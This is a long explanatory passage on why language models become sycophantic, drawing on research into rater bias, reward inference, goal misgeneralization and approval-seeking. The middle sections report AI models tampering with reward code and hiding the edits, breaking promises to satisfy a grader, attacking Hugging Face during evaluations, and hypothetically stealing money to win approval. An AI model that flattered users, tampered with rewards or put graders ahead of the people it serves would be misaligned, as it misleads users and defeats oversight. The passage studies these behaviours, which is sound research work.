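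*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes one theoretical justification for the model, in which a person starts out indifferent between the options and can spend only limited effort finding out which is best. This fits a hurried annotator reasonably well. The more effort the person can spend, the higher k is.

The formula also covers thumbs-up ratings. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats praise as a choice between what the system did and what the person expected it to do. If k is 1 and an answer is as good as expected, the chance of praise is 50 percent. If the person expected an answer one point worse, the chance rises to 73 percent. A chatbot that lowered its users' expectations could therefore get more praise for the same answers.

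Random slips do little harm if there are enough ratings. The better option still wins most of the time, and more data make its lead clearer. A shared bias doesn't average out. If 60 percent of raters choose an agreeable answer over a correction, the formula requires that

k × (r(agreeing) − r(correcting)) = 0.405

For any positive k, the agreeable answer must have the higher value. Lowering k, which means treating raters as more careless, only makes the inferred preference stronger. The formula cannot represent a rater who values the correction more but still tends to choose the agreeable answer.

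Adding a term for bias makes room for such a rater. With k set to 1, the requirement becomes

r(agreeing) − r(correcting) + bias = 0.405

A rater who chooses agreement over the correction 60 percent of the time could have no bias and value agreement 0.405 points more, or have a bias of 1 toward agreement and value the correction 0.595 points more. Both explanations predict the same 60 percent, so no number of further ratings of the same pair would show which is true.

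*Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that mistaking bias for noise makes reward inference much worse. It compared inference that used the right model of a person's irrationality with inference that assumed Boltzmann noise, both in randomly generated decision problems and in a driving task. In many cases, knowing the type of bias was enough, even with the wrong estimate of its strength. A developer who knew that raters lean towards agreement might therefore do much better than one who treated every error as a random mistake, though the results did not cover flattery.

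*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) proposes a model that allows for consistent mistakes. In the paper's experiments, this model predicted people's behaviour better than the standard one. The paper also argues that nobody should trust a model to infer an unknown reward from behaviour if it cannot explain what people do when their reward is known.

### Why ratings cannot separate taste from bias

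A better model of bias requires evidence about which choices are biased. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot provide this evidence. They study inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to recover a person's reward function from their behaviour.

They split a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, carelessness and bias. A pair is compatible with the observed behaviour π if

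p(R) = π

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. This holds even if we know exactly what the person would do in every situation. An AI system that had no other information and acted on a guess about the person's reward function could not rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

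Applied to a rater who consistently chooses flattering answers, the result allows all of these explanations:

- The rater likes flattery and chooses well.
- The rater wants honest answers but has a bias towards flattery.
- The rater dislikes flattery and reliably picks the answer they like least.
- The rater wants nothing and chooses flattery out of habit.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this principle does not rule out the last two explanations, though most people would dismiss them at once. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any compatible pair contains the behaviour, since applying the planner to the reward generates it. A program that generates the behaviour needs only a few more instructions to build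 a planner that ignores all rewards, or a reward that gives one point for whatever the person does. These empty explanations are therefore among the simplest available.

If (p, R) fits a person's behavior, then so does (−p, −R), in which the person wants the opposite and pursues it in the opposite way. The second program is barely longer than the first, so favoring the simpler explanation doesn't even distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

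The realistic explanation is probably much longer, because a full account of a person would have to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim about length is a conjecture. The formal results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the realistic explanation was a single character.

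People nevertheless judge each other's wants and biases every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. One might be that a person's judgment after checking the facts counts for more than their judgment before. A rater who chose a flattering answer and withdrew the choice after looking up the facts would show a bias under that assumption, but without it has only behaved in two different ways. Asking raters whether they want honesty doesn't avoid the problem, because their replies are also behaviour, and someone has to decide how much weight to give them.

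This limits what anyone can conclude from the agreement bias that researchers have measured in ratings and reward models. The measurements show which answers people choose, but not whether the choice should count as a taste or a bias. Calling it a taste supports the "no fault" verdict, while calling it a bias supports the view that the fault is in the objective. That judgment has to come from outside the ratings, from a source such as OpenAI's guidelines against sycophancy.

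The same problem arises when an agent may have changed what a person wants. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider an agent that can make a person behave differently, for example through manipulative advertising. The person's behaviour afterwards is consistent both with having new wants and pursuing them rationally, and with having the old wants but no longer acting on them. They define an agent as overriding a person's reward function if it puts the person in a situation where their behaviour serves that reward very badly. This definition matches the channel reading well, but applying it requires knowing the original reward, which behaviour could not reveal. They also acknowledge an odd consequence, which is that an agent that fails to make an irrational person perfectly rational has also overridden that person's reward function.

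### People who preferred the sycophantic model

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) provides a good test of the three standards, because the answers that people rated highly also affected how they dealt with others. The study examined what it calls social sycophancy, which means affirming the user personally, including their actions, perspectives and self-image. This differs from agreeing on facts, and a model can do it even while rejecting what the user literally said.

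The team first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. It measured how often each model affirmed the user's action, as a share of replies that explicitly affirmed or rejected it.

| Prompts | Number | Human baseline | Average across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48% above the baseline |
| Reddit posts whose authors the community judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
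| Statements describing harmful actions | 6,560 | None reported | 47% |

Overall, Cheng and colleagues report that models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The chart for the advice questions labels each model with its difference from the human rate, so the 48 percent there appears to mean percentage points. The zero for the Reddit posts is a result of how the team selected them. The rates also exclude replies that took no clear side. A typical model gave an explicit verdict on only 885 advice questions and 1,432 harmful actions, so the rates cover a minority of its replies to those prompts.

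The experiments that followed involved 2,405 people. About two-thirds imagined themselves in a dilemma from Reddit, where the community had judged the person to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. The other 800 discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model in an eight-turn live chat.

In the live chats, people who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25 percent more "in the right" than those who talked to the other model. They were also about 10 percent less willing to apologise or take other steps to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas, where willingness to make repairs fell by 21 to 28 percent. In an exploratory comparison of messages that participants wrote to the other person, 75 percent of those who had received criticism apologised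 or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received affirmation.

The participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic replies, rating them 9 to 15 percent higher for quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more, and in the live chats and one set of imagined dilemmas they were 13 percent more likely to say they would return to it. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it, but the reply still influenced them. A warmer or more neutral tone made no significant difference to their judgments of the conflict.

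Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with disapproval, without a neutral condition, because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more apologetic. The study also measured intentions after only one interaction, and all participants were from the United States.

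On the ratings standard, the sycophantic model is simply the better one. People gave it higher marks and wanted to use it again.

The informed-rater standard reveals a fault but doesn't show clearly whether it lies in the objective or the feedback channel. Participants often described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it had only echoed their own view. Presumably many would have rated it lower if they had known this, which suggests a fault in the objective. But participants rated the model after it had made them surer of themselves. Some may have thought the advice was good because it had convinced them, which suggests a fault in the channel. The study doesn't separate people who liked the validation from people who believed it. Having the same participants rate the model again after hearing the other person's side would help to tell them apart.

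By the interests standard, the objective is at fault, at least where the failure to apologise damages a relationship worth keeping. The case is stronger for the imagined dilemmas than for the live chats, because no one had established who was to blame in the real conflicts, and some of those participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The other person in the conflict also has interests but never rates the reply. The researchers did not train a model on these ratings, so the study shows only what such training would reward.

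### Can raters resist a persuasive model?

The informed-rater standard is easiest to apply if real raters can come close to meeting it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that careful people with enough information would notice a model steering them. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

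In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a statement about British policy, talked to an AI system or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a non-political chat. The AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters against the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

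The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

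People were poor at noticing errors. They were barely more likely to feel that a persuader had lied or made things up when a larger share of the persuader's claims were false (r = 0.05). False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling that they had learned a lot. This makes it hard to find raters who are both informed and uninfluenced, because the information was what influenced people. A rater who feels well informed after reading a long answer may have absorbed many errors.

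These results concern attitudes and, in one experiment, donations to charity. The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade, and nobody graded its answers to train it. The experts did the persuading, and the people they tried to convince were ordinary participants in online studies, so the experiments don't show that a specialist would be equally easy to mislead on their own subject. The AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue, but that is little evidence of how well experts resist. Wen and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their evaluators could check the passage or run the code, but still approved more wrong answers after the model was trained.

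The category depends partly on how long the influence lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. If a rater accepts a bad argument once and later ratings are unaffected, the rater lacked skill and the fault is in the objective. If the false belief lasts and affects later ratings, the model has left the rater without correct information, so it is also defensible to call this a fault in the feedback channel. The decay suggests that a single conversation rarely produces a lasting change, but the study did not test repeated conversations, which matter more for someone who uses a chatbot every day.

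### How much an idealised rater can settle

A critic could argue that the informed-rater standard is too vague to decide anything. No real rater is uninfluenced, and there is no list of the facts an informed one must know. The rater's verdict may also depend on the order in which they learn those facts. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky on a well-known puzzle about risky choices. People disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of them. If an informed rater's verdict depends on which argument they heard last, the standard may not yield a single answer.

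*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* raises a similar difficulty, because its mathematics doesn't determine which version of a person deserves authority. In its example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, most readers will feel that his original judgment should count, but the same numbers can also fit a story in which the influence seems desirable.

It is also unclear why an idealised rater's opinion should matter. If it matters because such a rater would recognise what is good for people, then the appeal to the rater rests on the interests standard. If the reason is respect for people's own choices, it is odd to replace the choices they made with ones they never made.

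The best reply is that many cases do not depend on the details. A user whose chatbot falsely confirms a restaurant booking would withdraw the good rating on learning that there was no table, regardless of what else they know or the order in which they learn it. The same is true of the robot hand that never touched the object, and of a program that fails most of its tests. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* calls a decision problem normatively unambiguous if at least one policy is best by every version of the person's standards. Developers could similarly call a rating mistaken when every plausible informed version of the rater would reject it.

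This reply works for most cases where the rater lacks information or skill, because there is a fact for the rater to learn. It also works for some flattery, such as praise for a business plan that rests on an arithmetic error. It works much less well when the model has changed what the rater wants. Everyone may agree that the model caused the change, and so that the fault is in the feedback channel, but informed people can still disagree about whether the change did harm.

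It also leaves out much of the advice that Cheng and colleagues studied. Suppose someone describes a quarrel with a friend and gets a reply that takes their side. Given all the facts, one person would wish the model had explained the friend's view, while another would still have wanted support that evening and planned to think about the friend later. More information about the quarrel would not settle which person's preference the reward should follow.

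## Approval as a goal the model has learned

With a standard for ratings, we can determine whether a flattering answer deserved its score, but not what the model learned from the score. The model may have learned a habit of agreeing with people or, as the goal reading holds, it may have learned to pursue approval and agree with people because agreeing usually earns approval.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model's objective by its behaviour. Under this definition, a model has an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing it in many different settings, including settings that training did not cover. Calling approval a learned goal in this sense does not imply that the model has desires.

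### Two models with the same training record

Two chatbots could give identical answers throughout training, and receive identical ratings, for different reasons. The first agrees out of habit whenever a user states an opinion. The second seeks approval, so it predicts which answer people will like best and gives that one, which in training nearly always meant agreeing. Researchers could not use the training record to tell them apart, but the two would behave differently in new situations.

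| New situation | Habitual model | Approval-seeking model |
|---|---|---|
| A user says they dislike flattery and want blunt criticism | Keeps agreeing | Criticises, perhaps more than the work deserves |
| An expert will check some of the claims | Keeps agreeing | Corrects the errors the expert is likely to catch |
| The model can edit the log that raters use to judge its work | Leaves the log alone | Edits the log if that should improve its ratings |
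| Nobody will rate the answer | Keeps agreeing | Hard to predict, as there is no approval to win |

The approval-seeking model can easily look more honest than the habitual one. If developers tested both models on users who asked for criticism, only the approval-seeking model would pass.

These predictions assume that the model can detect the change. If flattery stopped earning approval without any visible sign, both models would go on flattering. The predictions also apply only before further training. If raters marked flattery down for long enough, the habit would weaken, and the approval-seeking model would learn that flattery no longer worked. A drop in flattery after retraining is therefore weak evidence of which kind of model the developers had.

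Selective flattery doesn't prove that a model has a goal either. Williams and colleagues' chatbots treated susceptible users differently from others, but training had rewarded that pattern, so a learned habit of responding to certain cues in the conversation would explain it. To show that a model pursues approval, researchers need to see it seek approval in a way that training never rewarded.

Anyone who says a model seeks approval also needs to specify whose approval they mean. Marks and colleagues distinguish a model that does what it predicts the user will prefer from one that does what it predicts a reward model will score highly. These aims usually lead to the same answer, but they conflict if, for example, the reward model gives long answers higher scores and the user wants a short one.

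### When approval-seeking counts as misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for an agent that has learned from a reward R. In a new environment, the agent earns little of that reward but still acts capably, and it appears to be optimising a different reward, R′. They call R the intended objective and R′ the behavioural objective. To exclude agents that are simply malfunctioning, their formal definition adds a condition on the agent's behaviour τ in the new environment, which must hold on average:

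p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

Here p_agt(τ) is the probability of the behaviour if an agent pursuing some reward produced it, averaged over many possible rewards. Similarly, p_dev(τ) is the probability of the behaviour if a fixed rule with no aim produced it, averaged over many possible rules. The behaviour has to look more like the pursuit of a reward than the output of a fixed rule.

The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* also covers systems that learn without reinforcement learning. It requires that the feedback in training was correct. In the new setting, the model must be able to achieve the intended goal, if necessary after a little extra tuning, but behave consistently with some other goal. The model doesn't need to want that other goal or represent it internally.

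One of the paper's examples resembles sycophancy. An agent in a simulated 3D world earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training it often had a partner, a bot that always visited them in that order, and it learned to follow the bot. The researchers then replaced the bot with one that always chose the wrong order. The agent kept following and did far worse than an agent moving at random, although it could observe its own penalties. The reward had depended only on the order of the spheres, but the agent had learned to follow its partner because doing so earned that reward in training.

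Whether approval-seeking counts as goal misgeneralization depends on the ratings used in training. If they already rewarded flattery, a model that flatters to win approval is doing what earned it reward, and the fault is in the objective. The model may have approval as a goal, but it has not misgeneralized in the strict sense, because it generalized correctly from a bad reward.

Suppose instead that raters checked every claim and rewarded only accuracy. Only true answers would then win approval during training, so the ratings would perfectly fit either a goal of telling the truth or a goal of winning approval. A model that had learned to seek approval would later tell users they were right if they preferred to hear that and could not check its answers. This is goal misgeneralization in the strict sense, because the feedback was correct and the model was able to tell the truth.

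Real ratings are usually somewhere in between. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that developers can specify a goal imperfectly and the model can then also generalise badly from it. For example, suppose a model answers 1,000 questions in training. The user is right about 500 of them. Raters catch the user's mistake in another 400 and approve only answers that correct it. In the last 100, they miss the mistake and approve only answers that agree with the user.

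| Strategy | User right (500) | Mistake raters catch (400) | Mistake raters miss (100) | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always be accurate | 500 | 400 | 0 | 900 |
| Always agree | 500 | 0 | 100 | 600 |
| Give the answer raters will approve of | 500 | 400 | 100 | 1,000 |

Mostly accurate ratings strongly discourage a blanket habit of agreeing, but they still favour approval-seeking over honesty. If the model later flatters users about questions like the last 100, it is doing what the ratings rewarded, and the objective is at fault. If it also starts hiding evidence so that people no longer catch the other mistakes, the ratings never rewarded that, and misgeneralization is the better description. Correcting the 100 bad ratings would remove the advantage of approval-seeking but would not ensure that the model learned honesty, because both strategies would then earn 1,000 approvals.

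*Goal Misgeneralization* discusses a real case of this uncertainty, in which a user asked InstructGPT how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught and it gave detailed advice. The researchers speculate that training included few harmful questions, so a goal of always being informative fitted the ratings as well as the intended goal did. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so the raters might have preferred the harmful answer. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that raters had disagreed about such answers. The researchers therefore leave open whether this was misgeneralization. Similarly, a developer who finds a flattering answer can't tell whether the model misgeneralized until they know how raters treated similar answers in training.

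### Cotra's argument for "sycophants"

In 2021, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argued that training on human approval could produce models that pursue approval. She compared developers to a child who must hire an adult to run a company and can judge the candidates only by how they behave during hiring. A "saint" wants what is good for the child. A "sycophant" wants the child's praise, and will get it by doing things it knows the child would not want. A "schemer" has plans of its own and behaves well to get the job. Models of all three kinds could perform equally well in training.

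People sometimes approve of bad work because it looks good. A sycophant, meaning a model that aims for approval, can therefore score as well as a model that aims to do good work, and better wherever people make mistakes. Training favours high scores, so it could select the sycophant. This would do little harm while people could check most of the model's work, but the harm would grow as they relied on it for work they could not judge.

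*Goal Misgeneralization* describes an extreme hypothetical version. Programmers train a model to write software changes, and it learns to pursue their clicks on the button that accepts a change. At first, the best way to get clicks is to write useful code. Once the model understands its situation better, it hacks into financial systems and steals money to bribe people to click. The researchers consider this exact story quite implausible, but they know of no concrete technical reason why such a catastrophe could not happen.

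The argument depends on the model learning to pursue approval, which high reward doesn't guarantee. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites Alexander Turner's point that a model can consistently earn high reward without having any concept of reward. Training may simply have made the rewarded behaviours more likely. This is a good objection to the claim that approval-seeking is inevitable, but Cotra claims only that it could happen. The objection also weakens as training becomes more varied, because a fixed set of habits may be enough for a narrow task, whereas predicting what the judge wants works on almost any task.

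Langosco and colleagues give another reason to expect a model to learn habits rather than a goal of approval. They suggest that agents tend to learn substitutes for the intended goal that are simpler or bring reward more often. Agreeing with the user is simpler than working out what a rater will like. However, a language model has trained on a great deal of text about what pleases people before anyone rates its answers, so approval may not be a hard goal for it to learn.

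Cotra's categories also don't cover every case. A model could try to serve people but misjudge their interests, which would make it a flawed saint rather than a sycophant. It could also seek approval in some settings and act from habit in others.

Developers could watch for these tendencies while models are still weak and change the training early. This might work as long as people can recognise when the approved answer is not the good one. However, a sycophantic model would also do well on any test where the examiners' approval decides the result.

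### A model trained to please reward models

Marks and colleagues deliberately built a model with a goal of this kind. They trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on fictional documents about a supposed Oxford study of reward models. According to the documents, reward models make 52 systematic errors. For example, they give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong in the dish, and lower scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor.

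The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors, using demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning. They held out the other five and removed any demonstration in which one of those five could have applied. For one held-out error, the documents claimed that reward models prefer Chinese-language answers that compliment the user. The next table gives the average share of answers where an error could apply in which the model exploited it.

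| Stage of training | The 47 trained errors | The 5 held-out errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After the demonstrations | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The original rates are above zero because any model sometimes puts chocolate in a recipe or compliments a user. Training on the documents alone made little difference. But training on the 47 errors also made the model exploit the five held-out errors more often, although it had never been rewarded for exploiting those. The model did this much less often when the researchers left out the documents and kept the rest of the training, so the increase depended on what it had learned about reward models.

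The team also tested whether the model would use a new way of earning approval. They gave it several news articles, one of which described a newly discovered error, such as a preference for blocks of code, and then asked it about a different article. The model was more likely to adopt the preference if the article attributed it to reward models than to mathematicians, academic reviewers or others. The original model showed almost no difference. A habit of following suggestions would not explain this result, so it is strong evidence that the model had the goal the researchers meant to give it.

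The experiment by Marks and colleagues shows that a language model can have this goal, but not how often ordinary training produces it, because the researchers built the model to have it. They gave the model a list of invented errors and then rewarded it for exploiting most of them. To produce the demonstrations, they told the model to maximise its score and plan how to do so in private notes, which they deleted before training. A version trained without demonstrations also acquired the goal, but it still had the documents and the specially designed reward. The team didn't use a real reward model for the reinforcement learning, because real reward models penalise answers that exploit these errors.

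### From flattery to changing the reward

If flattery is one means to a more general end, rewarding it might encourage other ways of earning reward. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model in a series of settings where it could earn reward by gaming the task. The model began by echoing users' political views, and later could, for example, alter a checklist to hide unfinished work. In the final setting, used only for testing, it could raise its reward by editing a copy of its own training code.

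The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 percent, and hid the edit in seven of them. A control model, trained only to be helpful, never tried to edit its reward in 100,000 trials. Retraining a model from the series to stop being sycophantic greatly reduced reward tampering but did not eliminate it. Adding training meant to make the model helpful, honest and harmless did not significantly change the rate.

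A simple habit of agreeing would not lead a model to edit code, so the model must have learned something more general, perhaps a goal of earning reward or just a readiness to take shortcuts. The training encouraged several kinds of dishonesty before the test, so the result does not show that sycophancy alone leads to tampering. Retraining that reduced flattery also reduced tampering. A shared goal would explain this, but so would separate habits with something in common.

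Anthropic made tampering easier to find by telling the model that it was in training and giving it a private place to plan. Even so, the model left its reward alone in more than 99.8 percent of trials. Anthropic does not claim that models in use at the time would tamper with their reward in realistic conditions.

### Separate forms of sycophancy

A model with a single goal of winning approval would presumably both agree too readily and praise too much. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) looked for a common basis for these behaviours inside several language models. It used simple arithmetic and factual questions that the models could answer correctly when nobody suggested an answer, which allowed it to compare agreement with a false claim, agreement with a true claim, and exaggerated praise.

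A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. For each behaviour, Vennemeyer and colleagues took the average activations for responses that showed it and subtracted the average for responses that did not:

w = average(h with the behaviour) − average(h without it)

Here h stands for the activations and w is a direction associated with the behaviour. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions match, where 1 means they are the same and 0 means they are unrelated. The similarity between the directions for true and false agreement was about 0.99 in early layers. It fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The praise direction's similarity to each of the other two stayed below 0.2 in all layers.

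The researchers then added these directions to the activations as the models answered. In a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, adding the direction for false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers. The largest effect on either of the other behaviours averaged 1.0 point. Praise was less cleanly separate from the other behaviours in a smaller Llama model, where adding the praise direction changed the rate of praise by 38.8 points and the rate of another behaviour by 7.9.

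These results count against the simplest version of the goal reading, in which one internal drive controls both agreement and praise. They don't rule out a shared goal, because a model could pursue approval through separate skills, just as a salesperson may use both compliments and discounts to make a sale. Vennemeyer and colleagues studied only linear directions at one point in each layer, and they acknowledge that other shared structure may exist. Their naturalistic tests also covered agreement better than praise.

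The results also fit poorly with the simplest version of the habit explanation, that sycophancy is just a reflex to repeat what the user said. Such a reflex would not obviously lead the models to represent true and false agreement differently. The models seem to have retained some information about whether the claim was true even when they endorsed it. That is compatible with a goal of approval, but also with a learned habit of deferring to people despite having the right answer.

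Claude 2 was sycophantic before its reinforcement learning, when it had not yet received any ratings, so its sycophancy cannot have begun because it had learned to pursue them. Imitating polite or deferential writing might have been enough to make it agree with people. Later training could still turn that habit into one of several methods of winning approval.

### Evidence of reward-seeking in 2026

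More direct evidence about goals comes from changing what a model believes about its reward. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this to look for reward seekers among models trained mainly on tasks with automatic scoring. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents the process that scores its outputs (its grader) and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. This degree can vary between settings for the same model.

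Their method uses two copies of the same model. They trained one copy on invented documents claiming, for example, that OpenAI's grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. The documents for the other copy reversed the preferences. The measure of reward-seeking compares how often each copy used a given style:

gap = rate when the grader prefers it − rate when users prefer it

A positive gap means the model tended to side with the grader. The documents had to set the grader's wishes against users' wishes because a model that learned only what the grader wanted might assume that users wanted the same thing. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps correctly showed whom each version had learned to please.

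They then examined versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. Some of the invented documents claimed that the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and others claimed the reverse.

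| Version of o3 | Broken promises if the grader rewards completion | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before it saw any documents, so the large difference arose mainly because it became honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Its good behaviour depended on what it expected the grader to reward, as in the earlier example of a model that criticises users only when they reward criticism.

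Sensitivity to the grader also tended to rise during training across 14 coding evaluations, though more clearly in some than in others. Preferences among users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. Exploiting a faulty reward may therefore make a model more likely to seek reward in general, which is another reason to expect faults in the objective and the learned goal to occur together.

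Some models noticed that they were being tested, which makes this behaviour hard to measure. In one hand-picked transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that choice, so it would have looked loyal to users when it was trying to satisfy graders. The researchers put their claims into training documents rather than the prompt partly to avoid this problem. They acknowledge that differences between the sets of documents could have affected the results in ways they did not anticipate.

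METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported a related pattern outside such experiments. It concluded that OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July seemed mainly interested in how an evaluation's scorer worked.

This is much better evidence that models can become reward seekers than was available when Cotra made her argument, but it doesn't establish that they are sycophants in her sense. Højmark and colleagues count a model as a reward seeker whether it pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim, so their definition also covers the models Cotra calls schemers. Also, their grader was an automated process that scored code, so getting a high score did not involve flattering anyone.

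Højmark and colleagues suggest that a chat model trained on human feedback may be most aware of what earns reward in conversations. Their method could be adapted to test why such a model flatters users. One copy of the model would learn from documents claiming that raters reward frank criticism while users prefer agreement, and another copy would learn the reverse. If flattery were just a habit, both copies would flatter. A model that pursued users' approval would flatter only when it believed that users wanted agreement. A model that pursued high ratings would flatter only when it believed that raters rewarded agreement.

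## What each diagnosis implies for prevention

A developer who finds that a model flatters people usually has to choose a repair before any experiment has explained the cause. The choice therefore depends on a guess about the cause, and each repair works only under certain assumptions about raters.

### Removing the reward for agreement

If the reward favours agreement, the most direct repair is to subtract something from it whenever the model agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues work out how much. They look for a policy that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the starting model did, but otherwise stays as close as possible to what ordinary training would have produced. They prove that only one policy fits this description, and that developers can reach it by running ordinary training with a corrected reward:

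corrected reward = r − λ × A

As before, A is 1 if the answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The size of the penalty, λ, follows from the odds of agreement. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average over its correcting answers. Ordinary training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁ / m₀. The penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing answer by e^(−βλ), so

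new odds = starting odds × (m₁ / m₀) × e^(−βλ)

The new odds equal the starting odds when the last two factors cancel, which happens when

λ = (1 / β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already makes agreement less common, and the penalty is zero.

In the earlier example, 60 percent of raters chose the agreeing answer, and the model initially agreed with 30 percent of false beliefs. Every agreeing answer had a reward 0.405 higher than every correction, so the formula gives a penalty of 0.405 at any strength of training. At β = 1, ordinary training would have raised the odds of agreement from 3 to 7 to 4.5 to 7. The penalty divides those odds by 1.5, which returns the rate of agreement to 30 percent.

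The right penalty is harder to find when answers vary in quality. In the example where one agreeing answer in ten was terrible, the formula gives a penalty of about 0.30 at β = 1 and 0.38 at β = 5, and very light training needs no penalty. A developer who changes the strength of training therefore has to recalculate the penalty.

The correction disturbs training very little, because it scales down all agreeing answers by the same factor and doesn't change their ranking. But it only restores the rate of agreement from before reinforcement learning, so a model that was already sycophantic then, as Claude 2 was, will still be sycophantic afterwards.

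Developers also need to know which prompts contain a false belief and which answers endorse it. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all of them. This keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, although the rate can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others. They admit that agreement is hard to detect, since an answer can endorse a belief through selective framing without saying that the user is right.

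Small gaps in detection matter more as training gets heavier. Suppose the detector in the 30 percent example misses one agreeing answer in five, and the penalty is 0.405. At β = 1, the model agrees 32 percent of the time, so the penalty nearly works. At β = 10, it agrees 84 percent of the time, almost always in ways the detector misses, compared with 96 percent without any penalty.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tested a penalty of this general kind. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activations. They then subtracted the probe's score from the reward, weighted so that the original reward had more influence than the penalty.

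For the test, a language model commented on each of 300 poems three times: once with no hint of the user's opinion, once after the user said they really liked the poem, and once after the user said they really disliked it. GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. The researchers measured how much more often the model became more positive for users who liked a poem than for users who disliked it. When they used the original reward to pick the best of up to 32 comments, this gap widened as the number of candidates grew. The gap narrowed when they used the reward with the penalty.

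Shapira and colleagues cite this result as empirical support for a single penalty. It shows that subtracting a sycophancy signal can reverse the effect, but the test involved no false beliefs and no reinforcement learning. A policy trained for thousands of steps has many more chances to find answers that the probe misjudges than a procedure that chooses among 32 answers. The measure would also give a perfect score to a model that praised every poem equally. Papadatos and Freedman acknowledge that probes can be brittle and leave the effect on the model's other abilities for later work.

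### Changing who rates, and with what help

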